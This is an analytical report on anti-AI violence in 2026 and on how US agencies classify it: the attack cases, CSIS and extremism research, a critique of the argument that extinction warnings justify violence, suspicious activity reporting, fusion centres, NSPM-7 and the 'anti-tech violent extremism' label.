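Several European cases fit this account fairly well. In Germany, the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) sabotaged Berlin's power supply early in 2026, leaving thousands without electricity. It had also carried out major sabotage against Tesla in 2024. In France, an anarchist cell allegedly damaged electrical facilities near Bourges on the night of the Indianapolis shooting and cut power to nearby arms factories. A few days earlier, Italian police had detained a man in Rome for allegedly planning terrorist acts under Kaczynski's influence. Lubrano describes him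 as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to return to life before industry or even agriculture, and says he allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

AI was at most a secondary motive in the deadly attack on a San Diego mosque in May 2026. The two attackers, self-described eco-fascists, mentioned AI-generated content and Vice President J. D. Vance's links to the software company Palantir in their manifesto, according to tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*, a Croatian article based on *Guardian* reporting. But they chose to attack Muslims, and *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) groups the shooting with attacks modelled on the 2019 Christchurch massacre.

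The other case is a plot against a UFC fight at the White House, which the FBI said in June it had stopped. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that the Justice Department considers opposition to data centres one of the motives. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, describes a weaker connection. In one affidavit, investigators alleged that a suspect had recently been in contact with an anti-government religious group whose concerns included data centres using up local water. The group's concern is weak evidence of the suspect's own motives.

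| Case | Closest strand in Lubrano's account | What AI had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulkangruppe, Germany | Anarchist or eco-extremist; Abrams places it on the environmentalist far left | Little; the group sabotaged Tesla because it opposed Elon Musk |
| Bourges, France | Insurrectionary anarchist | No reported role |
| Rome suspect | Anarcho-primitivist, close to Kaczynski | Part of a hostility to technology in general |
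| San Diego mosque attackers | Eco-fascist | A side complaint |
| White House event plot | None | A complaint about data centres among a suspect's contacts |
| Indianapolis shooting | Unknown, since police have not identified the attacker | A local data centre |
| Daniel Moreno-Gama | None | Fear of extinction, the main subject of his writings |

The two attacks most clearly about AI therefore fit Lubrano's strands least. Moreno-Gama's grievance was existential in Lubrano's sense, but his reported writings are about AI and the people who build it, and show no sign that he wanted to dismantle industrial society. His Instagram name comes from the war on thinking machines in Herbert's novels, whose characters still use other advanced technology, such as spaceships.

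Abrams concludes that AI has begun to produce its own worldview, which can contribute to violence without an older ideology. Her essay *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for GNET, a research network on extremism, divides anti-technology extremists into two groups. Some want to destroy the entire industrial system or only one technology, such as AI. Others are hostile to technology as part of an ideology with different aims, as in San Diego.

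This wider definition covers Moreno-Gama, which is useful if others like him follow. But it also brings the category closer to ordinary politics, because many respectable people want to ban certain AI systems, while few people want to abolish electricity. If hostility to a single technology is included, only violence separates the extremist from the campaigner. The same is true of the grievances Lubrano describes, such as the existential grievance, which Geoffrey Hinton shares. Lubrano says these grievances are often legitimate and mostly held by people who reject violence.

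### How large the threat is

McCabe (2026) examined the record of anti-AI violence in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Exame's summary of the study, CSIS defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and want to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. The study concludes that the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home both meet this definition.

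The Altman case is easier to classify because prosecutors have a document in which the suspect allegedly states both the intention and the goal. In the Indianapolis case, nobody has been able to question the attacker, so the classification depends on inference. Thirteen shots at the door of an occupied house suggest an intention to kill, and the note suggests a political goal.

CSIS found that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but it found no wider or coordinated campaign. It saw no links between the April attackers, no organisation directing them, and no series of independent attackers inspired by one another. The signs that would change this assessment are coordination, imitation of earlier methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, and a spreading belief that protest and elections cannot slow the technology. CSIS thinks the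 number of Americans who fear AI matters much less than whether some of them come to see violence as acceptable.

The study's historical comparisons include both violent and mostly peaceful movements. After the police killings at Sharpeville in 1960 and the ban on the African National Congress, members of the ANC decided that peaceful politics had become impossible in South Africa and formed an armed wing in 1961. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, broke machines that threatened their wages. The Cold War movement against nuclear power and weapons stayed mostly peaceful, despite some destruction of property. It is the closest comparison to concern about catastrophic AI risk, since its supporters also feared mass death and accused governments of recklessness. The South African comparison is a poor one for now, because AI's critics in the United States can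 still vote, sue and march.

The caution is welcome, because critics said an earlier CSIS study read too much into a few events. In 2025 Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe wrote that left-wing terrorism in the United States was on track to reach historically high levels. Michael Jensen and Amy Cooter replied that the claim depended on just five plots and attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025). With numbers that small, a rise from one event to five is a 400% increase. The same problem affects any trend that begins with two attacks in one week of April 2026.

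The apparent size of the problem also depends on what one counts. According to the CSIS study, vandals in the United States had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, which use AI, by early September 2026. Counting each camera as an anti-AI attack suggests a national wave of violence, while counting only attacks intended to kill leaves two cases. Many of the vandals may have objected to police surveillance and had no view about AI research.

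No one has the data to settle whether anti-technology attacks are increasing. Lubrano says that researchers have yet to build a comprehensive global database of them, and that existing databases often mislabel them. Even Kaczynski frequently appears as an environmentalist. Lubrano nonetheless writes of a "quiet escalation" and Abrams of an accelerating trend. Both know the cases well and may be right, but without a consistent count for earlier years it is hard to tell whether there are more attacks or they are just getting more attention. If researchers recode old cases, as Lubrano recommends, they will need to search the years with few recorded attacks as carefully as 2026.

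### The argument that warnings license violence

A person who says that AI may kill everyone doesn't thereby tell anyone to attack an AI company. The worry is that a listener can get from the warning to the attack by steps that each seem reasonable:

1. AI will probably kill everyone, or nearly everyone.
2. It will happen soon, so there is no time to wait.
3. Voting, lobbying and protest will not stop it.
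4. Attacking the people or buildings responsible would make it less likely.
5. People may use violence to prevent mass death when nothing else will work.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because most people accept a version of its last step, that a bystander may use force to stop a murderer when the police cannot arrive in time. If the potential victims are all of humanity, even a small chance of saving them may seem to justify a great deal of force. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings follow this pattern, moving from "impending extinction" to a list of people to kill.

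The weakest step in the argument for violence is the claim that an attack would help. OpenAI would survive the death of its chief executive, and its competitors would have no reason to slow down. An attack also gives companies and governments a reason for more secrecy, and makes it politically riskier to be seen with people who want AI regulated. Even if extinction is at stake, a tiny chance of slowing AI doesn't justify an attack, because the stakes give equal weight to the chance of doing harm. By this reasoning, an attack that ruins the prospects of a treaty would itself be a catastrophe.

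Moreno-Gama seems to have realised that one death would not be enough and that he needed imitators, since he wrote of setting an example for others. Lubrano found sympathy for him online, including a comment that such attacks should happen every night, so imitation is a real danger. But by late October, CSIS had found no chain of attackers inspiring one another.

The claim that lawful methods will fail is more dangerous, because it is a matter of judgement and a despairing person can easily come to believe it. Most people who warn of catastrophe want testing, legislation or an international agreement, and they spend their time trying to persuade governments, which makes sense only if persuasion can work. Others speak as if catastrophe were already almost certain. A listener who takes them literally might give up, or might conclude that ordinary restraints no longer matter.

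Executives also tell the public that nothing can stop AI. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, blames what he calls "AI evangelism". The National reports his view that businessmen can make vulnerable people feel desperate when they describe AI as inevitable and disruptive. This explanation competes with the claim that pessimists are responsible, and in one respect it is better, because someone who warns of extinction and asks for a law implies that the law could help, whereas someone who calls AI inevitable implies that it couldn't.

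Veilleux-Lepage also thinks AI creates an *accountability gap*. When a company replaces a worker with software or an algorithm rejects a claim for benefits, the person harmed often can't find anyone who made the decision. Attackers want a culprit, so they may turn on whoever is most visible, such as a famous chief executive or a councillor who voted for a data centre. This would explain the choice of Altman and Gibson equally well, though their attackers seem to have had very different complaints. Nobody has yet tested the theory against a set of cases.

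### Who blamed whom after the Altman attack

Altman himself blamed words, mainly those of journalists. In a blog post after the attack, he mentioned an "incendiary article" about him, probably a *New Yorker* piece that questioned whether he could be trusted. Hindustan Times' *Who is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama?* quotes him as saying that someone had warned him the article made things more dangerous at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had brushed the warning aside, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

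Altman also called the fear and anxiety about AI justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The request was fair, given that someone had just attacked his house. But a magazine's doubts about a powerful executive are ordinary journalism, and nothing in the reported parts of Moreno-Gama's document suggests that the article influenced him. He had arrived in San Francisco on 6 April and had been writing about extinction long before that.

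It is also awkward to blame AI's opponents for extinction warnings, because Altman and some of his rivals signed the 2023 extinction statement. A young man who believed that AI might end humanity could have cited Altman in support. If publishing such warnings is dangerous, the companies have contributed to the danger, and they have a larger audience than any protest group.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, was the group under most pressure after the attack. Moreno-Gama had posted on its Discord chat server. SFist reported that PauseAI told the authorities he was not a member of the group and that the posts were about two years old. PauseAI then banned him from the server and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Some press accounts accurately called him a member of the server, but this is easy to misread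 as membership of PauseAI. Anyone can join an open server, and the organisers may never learn who they are.

In its statement, PauseAI answers the charge that it approves of violence, but not the separate charge that its message leads some people to violence against its wishes. Campaigners can reply that every serious warning carries this risk. Doctors who say that a factory is poisoning a town might inspire someone to attack the owner, but few people would want the doctors to keep quiet. This reply is convincing if the warning is honest and the speaker has reasons for it, but less so if the speaker exaggerates the certainty of disaster or describes named engineers as murderers.

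Another dispute is about force used by governments. Suppose states signed a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems, and agreed that if inspections and sanctions failed they could destroy a data centre that broke the limit. Someone who supports such a treaty believes that force may sometimes be justified to stop dangerous AI. A critic can say that this supporter agrees with the attacker on the main point, and disagrees only about who should use force.

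Supporting a treaty that governments could enforce by attacking data centres doesn't imply supporting private attacks on them, just as supporting prisons doesn't imply supporting kidnapping, although both involve locking someone up. Under a treaty, governments would publish the rule in advance, and the owner of a data centre could avoid any attack by obeying it. Officials would have to justify their decision to courts, voters or other states. The rule would also apply to every developer, so no company would gain from a rival's compliance. A private attacker decides alone that an attack is justified, gives his victims no way to comply and leaves the other companies free to continue. The treaty might still be bad foreign policy, since bombing another country's data centre could start a war.

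This reply does not settle the psychological worry that warnings of catastrophe may lead someone to violence. A person may accept the case for a treaty, see that no government is preparing one, and decide to act alone. The distinction between public and private force is a good reason not to, but whether it would persuade frightened people is an empirical question.

### What would show that warnings cause violence

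If the document is Moreno-Gama's, he gave fear of extinction as his reason, and that fear probably determined whom he chose to attack. But this doesn't show that he would have stayed peaceful if he had never read about AI risk. He also admired Mangione, and some people who are drawn to violence find a cause afterwards. To tell whether he did, investigators would need to know when he began to read about AI, when he first considered violence, and what else was going on in his life.

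The most relevant research so far on the wider population is a study, cited in Abrams's GNET essay, that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The finding should make campaigners uncomfortable, but an association does not show which came first, and people who distrust every institution might both fear technology and approve of violence. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction, and many more people tell surveys that violence is acceptable than commit it.

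An experiment could better test whether warnings increase support for violence. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, an executive's claim that AI is unstoppable, a report on job losses or an unrelated article, then ask them all about political violence. They could also compare a warning that ends with a call for legislation with one that ends in despair. This would show whether hopelessness increases support for violence more than fear does, as Veilleux-Lepage's argument implies. But the experiment would only measure attitudes over minutes or weeks, while the process that ends in an attack may take years.

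A third approach would compare attacks over time and between places. If warnings of extinction drive the violence, attacks should become more common as those warnings spread, and attackers should tend to mention extinction. If data centres drive it, attacks should cluster where companies are building them. Doing this properly would require the database that Lubrano says is missing.

The available cases support only limited conclusions, but they mostly count against extinction warnings as the main driver of the violence. Of the attackers and suspects described above, only Moreno-Gama appears to have made extinction his central theme. The Soufan Center (2026) examined anti-AI comments on social media and found that the opposition, including violent opposition, stemmed from economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns. Many users were also angry at companies and governments they saw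 as indifferent or undemocratic. The violent comments were few but increasing, and the most common threat was sabotage of data centres.

Katja Grace's survey found that belief in a serious chance of extinction is common among AI researchers, and they have gone on writing papers and signing letters, so the belief alone is not enough to make people violent. But a message that reaches millions of people can do harm by pushing just one of them into an attack. One person with that belief has allegedly tried to kill Altman, and his trial, if there is one, may reveal messages and reading history that would show how he came to think he should.

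## How American agencies turn reports into threat categories

After attacks like those of April 2026, police want to find the next attacker before he acts. American agencies built a procedure for this after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A guard or a member of the public reports something odd, an officer writes it up, and an analyst decides whether to share it nationally. Analysts also write bulletins that group incidents under a named category, which can affect where money and investigators go. National priorities, in turn, guide what officers look for.

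### From an observation to a suspicious activity report

If a security guard sees a stranger photographing the fence around a data centre, public guidance encourages the guard to call the police. The Virginia Fusion Center's *Resources* page defines suspicious activity as any behaviour that "could indicate" terrorism, and its examples include a vehicle parked in an odd place. In Maryland, Prince George's County's *What is Suspicious Activity* says that some of the behaviours it lists "could be innocent", and leaves that judgement to the police.

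The officer who takes the call may then write a suspicious activity report. The federal rules for sharing these reports, known as the Functional Standard, have become stricter. The Information Sharing Environment, the federal programme that issued the rules, at first applied them to behaviour that "may be indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. A later version, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reproduces, requires behaviour "reasonably indicative" of such planning.

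Next, an analyst checks whether the behaviour matches the standard's criteria and has a potential link to terrorism, a two-part test described in the Ninth Circuit's *Wiley Gill v. DOJ*. Courthouse News reports that analysts at fusion centres, the offices that share intelligence between federal agencies and local police, make this decision. A report that passes both parts goes into eGuardian, a database open to all participating agencies, with copies to a classified FBI system and the DHS intelligence office.

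The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples* divides the 16 kinds of behaviour in the criteria into two groups. Seven, such as break-ins, sabotage and threats, are mostly crimes in themselves. The other nine, which include photography and observation, may be innocent, so analysts need more information about them.

Photography counts when someone takes pictures in an "unusual or surreptitious manner" that would make a reasonable person suspect terrorism or another crime. The listed subjects include security cameras, perimeter fencing and rarely used entrances. Observation counts when someone's interest goes beyond that of a tourist or an engineer, for example when they take notes or measure distances. In one sample case, a man filmed a shopping mall at waist level, became nervous when guards noticed him, and said the video was for his brother. His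 camera also held footage of a public train system, but the example contains no mention of a crime.

Because the First Amendment generally protects these activities, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a local reprint of the criteria, limits reports of them to cases where an officer has specific facts that make an innocent explanation unlikely. The officer should not treat race, ethnicity, national origin or religion as grounds for suspicion.

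A resident who opposes a data centre might photograph its generators, count lorries and note when the cooling fans run, and so might a journalist. Under the standard, an officer should need further grounds for suspicion before reporting either of them. A woman in another sample case gave such grounds when she photographed chemical tanks from behind bushes and ran when a policeman approached. But a guard who has just read about a firebombing may find ordinary photography suspicious, and the officer hears the guard's account first.

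The Nationwide SAR Initiative has good reason to collect reports that look trivial. According to its *NSI Overview* (2012), a minor incident may become essential to preventing an attack once analysts combine it with similar ones. Three police forces might each see the same car near a different power station, and without a shared system, none would know about the other sightings.

Attackers are very rare, which makes them hard to identify from reports of suspicious behaviour. If, to use invented figures, one in 100,000 people who photograph large buildings were planning an attack, and guards reported 90% of the planners and 1% of everyone else, they would report about 1,100 innocent people for every planner they reported. The same problem affects any search for a rare crime. The Maryland officials say their list of behaviours comes from studies of successful and foiled attacks. Such studies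 can show what attackers do beforehand, but not how many other people do the same things.

Wiley Gill and other Americans sued over the standard and lost in 2019. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Gill v. DOJ* (2019), the judges accepted that the standard has practical effects, but held that the government did not have to invite public comment on it because it "requires significant analyst discretion" and so was not a binding rule.

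The standard is also lower than the one in the federal rule for criminal intelligence files (*Ninth Circuit Upholds the Standard for Use of Terrorist-Related Information*, 2019). The court accepted the difference because those files come from investigations, while suspicious activity reports help officials decide whether to begin one. A lower standard is reasonable for a tip that someone checks and discards, but the plaintiffs in *Gill et al v. Department of Justice et al* alleged that reports stay in federal databases for up to 30 years, even when the FBI finds no link to terrorism.

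The judges reviewed the 2015 version of the standard, which is also the source of the 16 behaviours. The Department of Justice's *Information Sharing Environment-Suspicious Activity Reporting (ISE-SAR) Functional Standard* (2023) updated it in August 2023, so some details may have changed.

### What fusion centres add

States and large cities run the fusion centres, which number 80 according to a document from the City of Santa Ana in California. The centres take reports from police, companies and the public, and pass them to DHS and to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which are teams of federal and local investigators. The centres also send bulletins to police and often to private companies.

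A bulletin usually requires broader judgement than a single report, because the analyst has to decide which incidents belong together, what caused them and who might be next. The Functional Standard does not help with these decisions, since it covers the sharing of individual reports. An analyst might put a vandalised camera, an angry post and a shooting in one bulletin because all three concern technology, and readers might then mistake the shared subject for a movement. The New York assessment that discusses fear of AI is a similar document, though it came from a city's own intelligence bureau.

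In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 146-page review of the centres. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reports that, after two years of work, the subcommittee concluded that the programme had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism. The subcommittee's staff had read more than 600 intelligence reports that the centres had submitted to DHS over about a year. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of the drafts. The department published 386 unclassified reports, and the subcommittee found no discernible connection to terrorism in almost 300 of them.

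Some reports covered plainly lawful activity. Security Magazine mentions one on a Muslim community group's recommended books, and others on people who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. DHS couldn't say exactly how much it had spent on the centres, and estimates of federal spending ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

DHS called the review outdated and inaccurate, and said it left out how much local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. This objection has some merit, because a fusion centre may help solve a murder or prepare for a flood without sending Washington a useful terrorism report. Officials also credited the centres with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. According to Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the subcommittee's parent committee soon denounced the review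 and said that fusion centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

Later audits did not settle the argument. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Suspicious Activity Reporting* that investigators were using the reports more, but that the programme's managers were not measuring the effect on security. In *Counterterrorism* (2023), it was still asking for improvements to the wider information-sharing system. The 2012 review is too old to describe the quality of today's bulletins, but the audits don't show that the system works either, because investigators can use a report without preventing anything.

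### Private firms and academic research

Analysts also draw on information from outside government. Consultancies sell forecasts of unrest, such as RANE's 2025 warning of a violent backlash against AI, and security firms report on protests near the sites they guard. Activists in Atlanta opposed a police training centre, and a letter published by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2023) cites a June 2022 email as evidence that DHS intelligence officials were in contact with Georgia police and the private companies guarding the site.

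A security firm guarding a building often sees a threat before anyone else. But its client may regard lawful opposition as a danger to the project, and the firm has a commercial reason to keep finding threats. The police have to separate danger to people from danger to the client's plans, which is hard if the firm's report doesn't.

Industry bodies circulate official language and research more widely. WaterISAC shares security information among water companies. Its notice to them, *U.S. Government Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy*, covers the national strategy, a Canadian intelligence report and the manifesto of the San Diego mosque attackers. It also recommends outside commentary, including pieces critical of the strategy. The notice uses the older police term "anarchist violent extremists", where the White House wrote "anarchists".

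Academic research can correct an analyst's mistakes. Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism, for example, gives reasons to distinguish a follower of Kaczynski from a resident worried about water. But someone condensing that research into a one-page bulletin could easily cut its qualifications, such as Lubrano's statement that most people with these grievances reject violence. Sourcing can also become circular. If a consultancy cites a police bulletin and a second police force cites the consultancy, a reader may think two independent sources agree.

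### The legal definition and the official categories

American law defines domestic terrorism by what people do and what they appear to intend. Under section 2331(5) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which Congress added in 2001, an activity must meet three conditions:

- It involves acts that are dangerous to human life and break federal or state criminal law.
- It appears intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect the conduct of a government by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
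- It occurs mainly within the United States.

The definition does not mention ideology. The shooting at Ron Gibson's house would probably meet all three conditions. Smashing a licence-plate camera is a crime, but it does not normally endanger anyone's life. Believing that AI will kill everyone is not a crime. Officials have the most room for error in the second condition, because they have to infer what an act "appears" to be for.

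Domestic terrorism is also not a federal crime in its own right. *Domestic Terrorism* (Berris and Foster, 2021), a study for Congress, explains that prosecutors instead use other laws against violent and destructive acts. So an agency can open a domestic terrorism investigation that ends in an arson charge.

The "violent extremism" categories are administrative. Officials create them to sort cases, assign staff and compile statistics, and they need no vote in Congress to add one. In a joint paper on terminology from November 2020, the FBI and DHS set out five:

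| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Racially or ethnically motivated violent extremism | Violence arising from bias, including white supremacist violence |
| Anti-government or anti-authority violent extremism | Militia, anarchist and "sovereign citizen" violence |
| Animal rights or environmental violent extremism | Violence on behalf of animals or nature |
| Abortion-related violent extremism | Violence by either side of the dispute |
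| All other domestic terrorism threats | Other ideological motives, including mixtures of personal grievance and belief |

In 2025 the FBI also began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who want to bring about the collapse of society out of a general hatred of it. The agencies say that advocating a political position or using strong rhetoric does not by itself make anyone a violent extremist.

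None of the five categories is about technology. An analyst could file a follower of Kaczynski under environmental extremism, an anarchist who attacks a data centre under anti-authority extremism, and someone like Daniel Moreno-Gama under "all other". A separate label for hostility to technology would group these cases and make them easier to count. It would also encourage officers to look for more of them among people who have little in common except that hostility.

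### What the 2025 memorandum orders

A threat category matters most when agencies assign money or investigators to it. On 25 September 2025 Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, also called National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It begins by citing recent violence, including the killings of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and a healthcare executive. In it, Trump claims that political violence "is not a series of isolated incidents and does not emerge organically", and blames organised campaigns under the banner of "anti-fascism".

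The memorandum tells the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate potential federal crimes involving recruiting or radicalising people for political violence. They must also investigate funders and staff of organisations who sponsor or assist the people committing these crimes. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on filing suspicious activity reports, which are financial records, not the police reports of the same name. The Internal Revenue Service must make sure no tax-exempt organisation is funding political violence. DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025) notes that Scott Bessent was running both bodies at the time, as Treasury secretary and acting tax commissioner.

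The memorandum lists beliefs, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility towards people with traditional views on family and religion, as "common threads animating this violent conduct". Its orders to investigators concern crimes and the people who fund or assist them, and it doesn't tell anyone to investigate a person merely for opposing capitalism. Some press accounts nevertheless say that it targets people for their beliefs. Common Dreams quotes one news organisation as saying that "targeting beliefs and protest activity" makes dissent itself a potential crime.

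Beliefs can still affect whom officials examine. The memorandum orders the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to organisations that coordinate political violence, so that agencies know where to direct their efforts. An official could take those motivations from the list of beliefs and start with groups that share them. The memorandum does not order officials to target beliefs, as has been claimed, but there is a real risk that they will do so when they carry it out.

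The memorandum also stretches the idea of terrorism by asking for guidance that includes "politically motivated terrorist acts" such as trespass and civil disorder. The statute requires danger to human life, but a protester can trespass without endangering anyone. The memorandum cannot change the statute, and it says that officials must follow existing law, but it can change which cases agencies prioritise. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum in effect adds charities and activists to the president's list of domestic enemies.

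The attorney general may also recommend groups for designation as a "domestic terrorist organization". A report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (July 2026) says no such designation exists in law. It also accuses the administration of diverting counterterrorism resources away from lethal threats and toward the president's opponents.

NSPM-7 does not mention AI, but investigators could apply its theory of violence to attacks on AI companies. The CSIS study of the April attacks found no organisation behind them and no link between the attackers. An investigator who starts from the memorandum would expect to find both an organisation and a link. The memorandum also directs federal agencies to question suspects about who organised and paid for their actions. Those are sensible questions to ask a man accused of firebombing a house, but if he has no backers,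 investigators might suspect a campaign whose chat server he once used.

The last part of the memorandum, NSPM-7, makes domestic terrorism a national priority area and orders new grants for police. On 4 December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent instructions for carrying it out to federal prosecutors, law enforcement agencies and the Justice Department's grant-making offices, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Grants can pay for useful work, such as protecting people whom extremists have threatened, but they also give police departments a reason to describe local disputes in terms of domestic terrorism.

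### What the 2026 strategy says

The White House released a new counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) reports that the strategy concentrates on three kinds of terrorist group: drug traffickers and international gangs, Islamist terrorists, and violent left-wing extremists, among whom it counts anarchists and anti-fascists. In the strategy, the administration promises not to use counterterrorism powers against Americans who "simply disagree with us".

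The government also promises, in a passage that The Washington Times quotes, to quickly identify violent, non-religious political groups whose ideology it describes as anarchist, anti-American and "radically pro-transgender". It intends to map these groups, identify their members and use law enforcement to cripple the groups before they can hurt anyone.

The plan covers only "violent" groups, so it is consistent with the promise to leave dissenters alone if officials apply that word strictly. Applying it strictly is difficult when officials want to act before an attack, because they must judge whether a group is violent from what its members say, own or plan. Ideology is easier to find than weapons or plans, but it is much weaker evidence of coming violence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) also contrasts the strategy's repeated promises not to use these powers for partisan purposes with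 its "ideologically charged" list of domestic threats.

Holmer (2026), in *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, objects that the strategy also omits racially and ethnically motivated violent extremism, the major official category that covers the far right. Lawfare reports that when Breitbart asked Sebastian Gorka, the White House's senior director for counterterrorism, whether the country faced a threat from the violent far right, he answered "No". When ProPublica asked about criticism of the plan, a White House spokeswoman said that Trump was "crushing terrorist threats". Less than two weeks after the strategy appeared, the self-described eco-fascists attacked the San Diego mosque.

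Opponents of AI are not among the strategy's three types of group. An anarchist who sabotages a data centre would fit the third, but someone who wants an AI treaty would not.

### Securitisation without a speech

NSPM-7 and the strategy fit the Copenhagen model fairly well, because a president publicly names a threat and calls for a forceful response. The earlier steps fit the Paris School better. The guard, the officer and the analyst each make a small decision that seems reasonable, partly because each expects someone else to check it. The guard leaves the judgement to the police, and the officer expects an analyst to review the report. The analyst can say that the report is only a lead, and the Ninth Circuit justified the lower standard in the same way.

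A category that includes fear of AI can enter police work without anyone arguing publicly that people with this fear are dangerous. The people it describes then have no opportunity to dispute it, and later officers may treat it as established because it is already in the files.

Routine work can also stop a suspicion from spreading. If an analyst rejects the guard's report about the photographer, the case stays within ordinary policing and nobody outside the office hears about it. The bulletins that reach the press are therefore a poor guide to how often the procedure turns lawful behaviour into a security matter. Better evidence would be the number of reports about AI's critics that analysts reject, how long they keep the rest, and what investigators do with them.

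## The "anti-tech violent extremism" label and what it says about fear of AI

The phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" became public on 26 May 2026, when WIRED published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw, who had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by DHS, the FBI and fusion centres. The phrase comes from the New York Police Department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. WIRED did not find it in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*.

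Other news outlets soon attributed the idea to the federal government. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, for example, begins with federal agencies warning of a new threat category, but it cites a New York City assessment for the label. The difference matters because a category adopted by the FBI would affect staffing and statistics across the country, while a city bureau can coin a phrase for a single paper.

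The FBI told both WIRED and Gizmodo that it "investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence", along with crimes that break federal law or threaten national security, and that it had no further comment. This is a fair description of the law, but the FBI did not say whether it uses the label. DHS and the New York bureau did not immediately respond to Gizmodo.

The public has seen only excerpts from these documents. The Debrief reports that the investigation relied at least partly on Freedom of Information requests, although several headlines called the documents leaked. An agency answering such a request can withhold pages or black out passages, and WIRED chose which sentences to quote. The excerpts therefore show some of what analysts wrote, but they are poor evidence of what the analysts left out.

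### What the New York bureau wrote

In the sentence most accounts quote, the New York bureau warned that AI might cause a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years. It thought this could set off big protests, some of which might "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". It considered large cities such as New York most at risk.

The sentence describes a chain of events in which AI disrupts people's lives, the disruption leads crowds to protest, some protests become disorderly, and some of the disorder turns into extremist violence. The analysts don't mention here what the protesters believe. Someone who has lost a job to software fits the description at least as well as someone who fears human extinction.

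The sentence is also hard to test. The bureau says that AI "may" cause chaos and that the chaos "may" lead to violence, but not how likely either step is, so the forecast will not have been wrong even if nothing happens in five years. The quoted text does not define "anti-tech violent extremist activity" either, so a reader cannot tell whether breaking a licence-plate camera would count.

The passage on "paranoid" views is more directly about fear of AI, but the public has only secondhand accounts of it. *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, which summarises WIRED's article for the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, says the bureau is watching anyone with "what it describes as paranoid views regarding AI". It also says the bureau named followers of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, as a possible inspiration for others. The Zizians are a small group with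 extreme views about AI that has been linked to several killings. Gizmodo says only that the bureau highlighted LaSota's arrest and trial.

The bureau may have been describing the beliefs of LaSota's followers and worrying that other people would copy them, or it may have meant that anyone with a paranoid fear of AI deserves attention. The narrower reading seems more likely, though the full passage could prove it wrong. Analysts writing about a murder case have an obvious reason to discuss the defendants' beliefs, and the word "anyone" comes from the website, not the bureau.

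### What the Pennsylvania and Virginia centres wrote

The Western Pennsylvania fusion centre wrote mainly about data centres as targets. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes its warning that "state-sponsored entities, criminal groups, and extremists", including "environmental extremists", might target them. The centre also worried that outsiders could use data centres to mine cryptocurrency, or use front companies to access American data.

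Little of the excerpt concerns opinions of AI, and nothing in it suggests that criticising AI makes someone dangerous. An analyst could write a similar paragraph about a port or a refinery.

The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center covers an area with one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, so it has good reason to think about their safety. Accounts of its warning differ on whether planning against them has already happened. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports the centre as saying that anti-government extremists have carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centres, while Computing reports that they may do so in future, under the influence of conspiracy theories.

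There has been at least one real plot against a data centre. Klippenstein recounts in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* that in 2021 the authorities arrested Seth Pendley and charged him with attempting to blow one up in Northern Virginia.

The centre also listed observing and photographing AI data centres as suspicious activity, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy reports that the list also included "implied" threats. All three appear in the federal criteria for suspicious activity reports, so the Virginia analysts probably copied them. But the federal standard requires specific facts that make an innocent explanation for photography unlikely. A guard who reads the list without that condition may report visitors simply for taking photographs.

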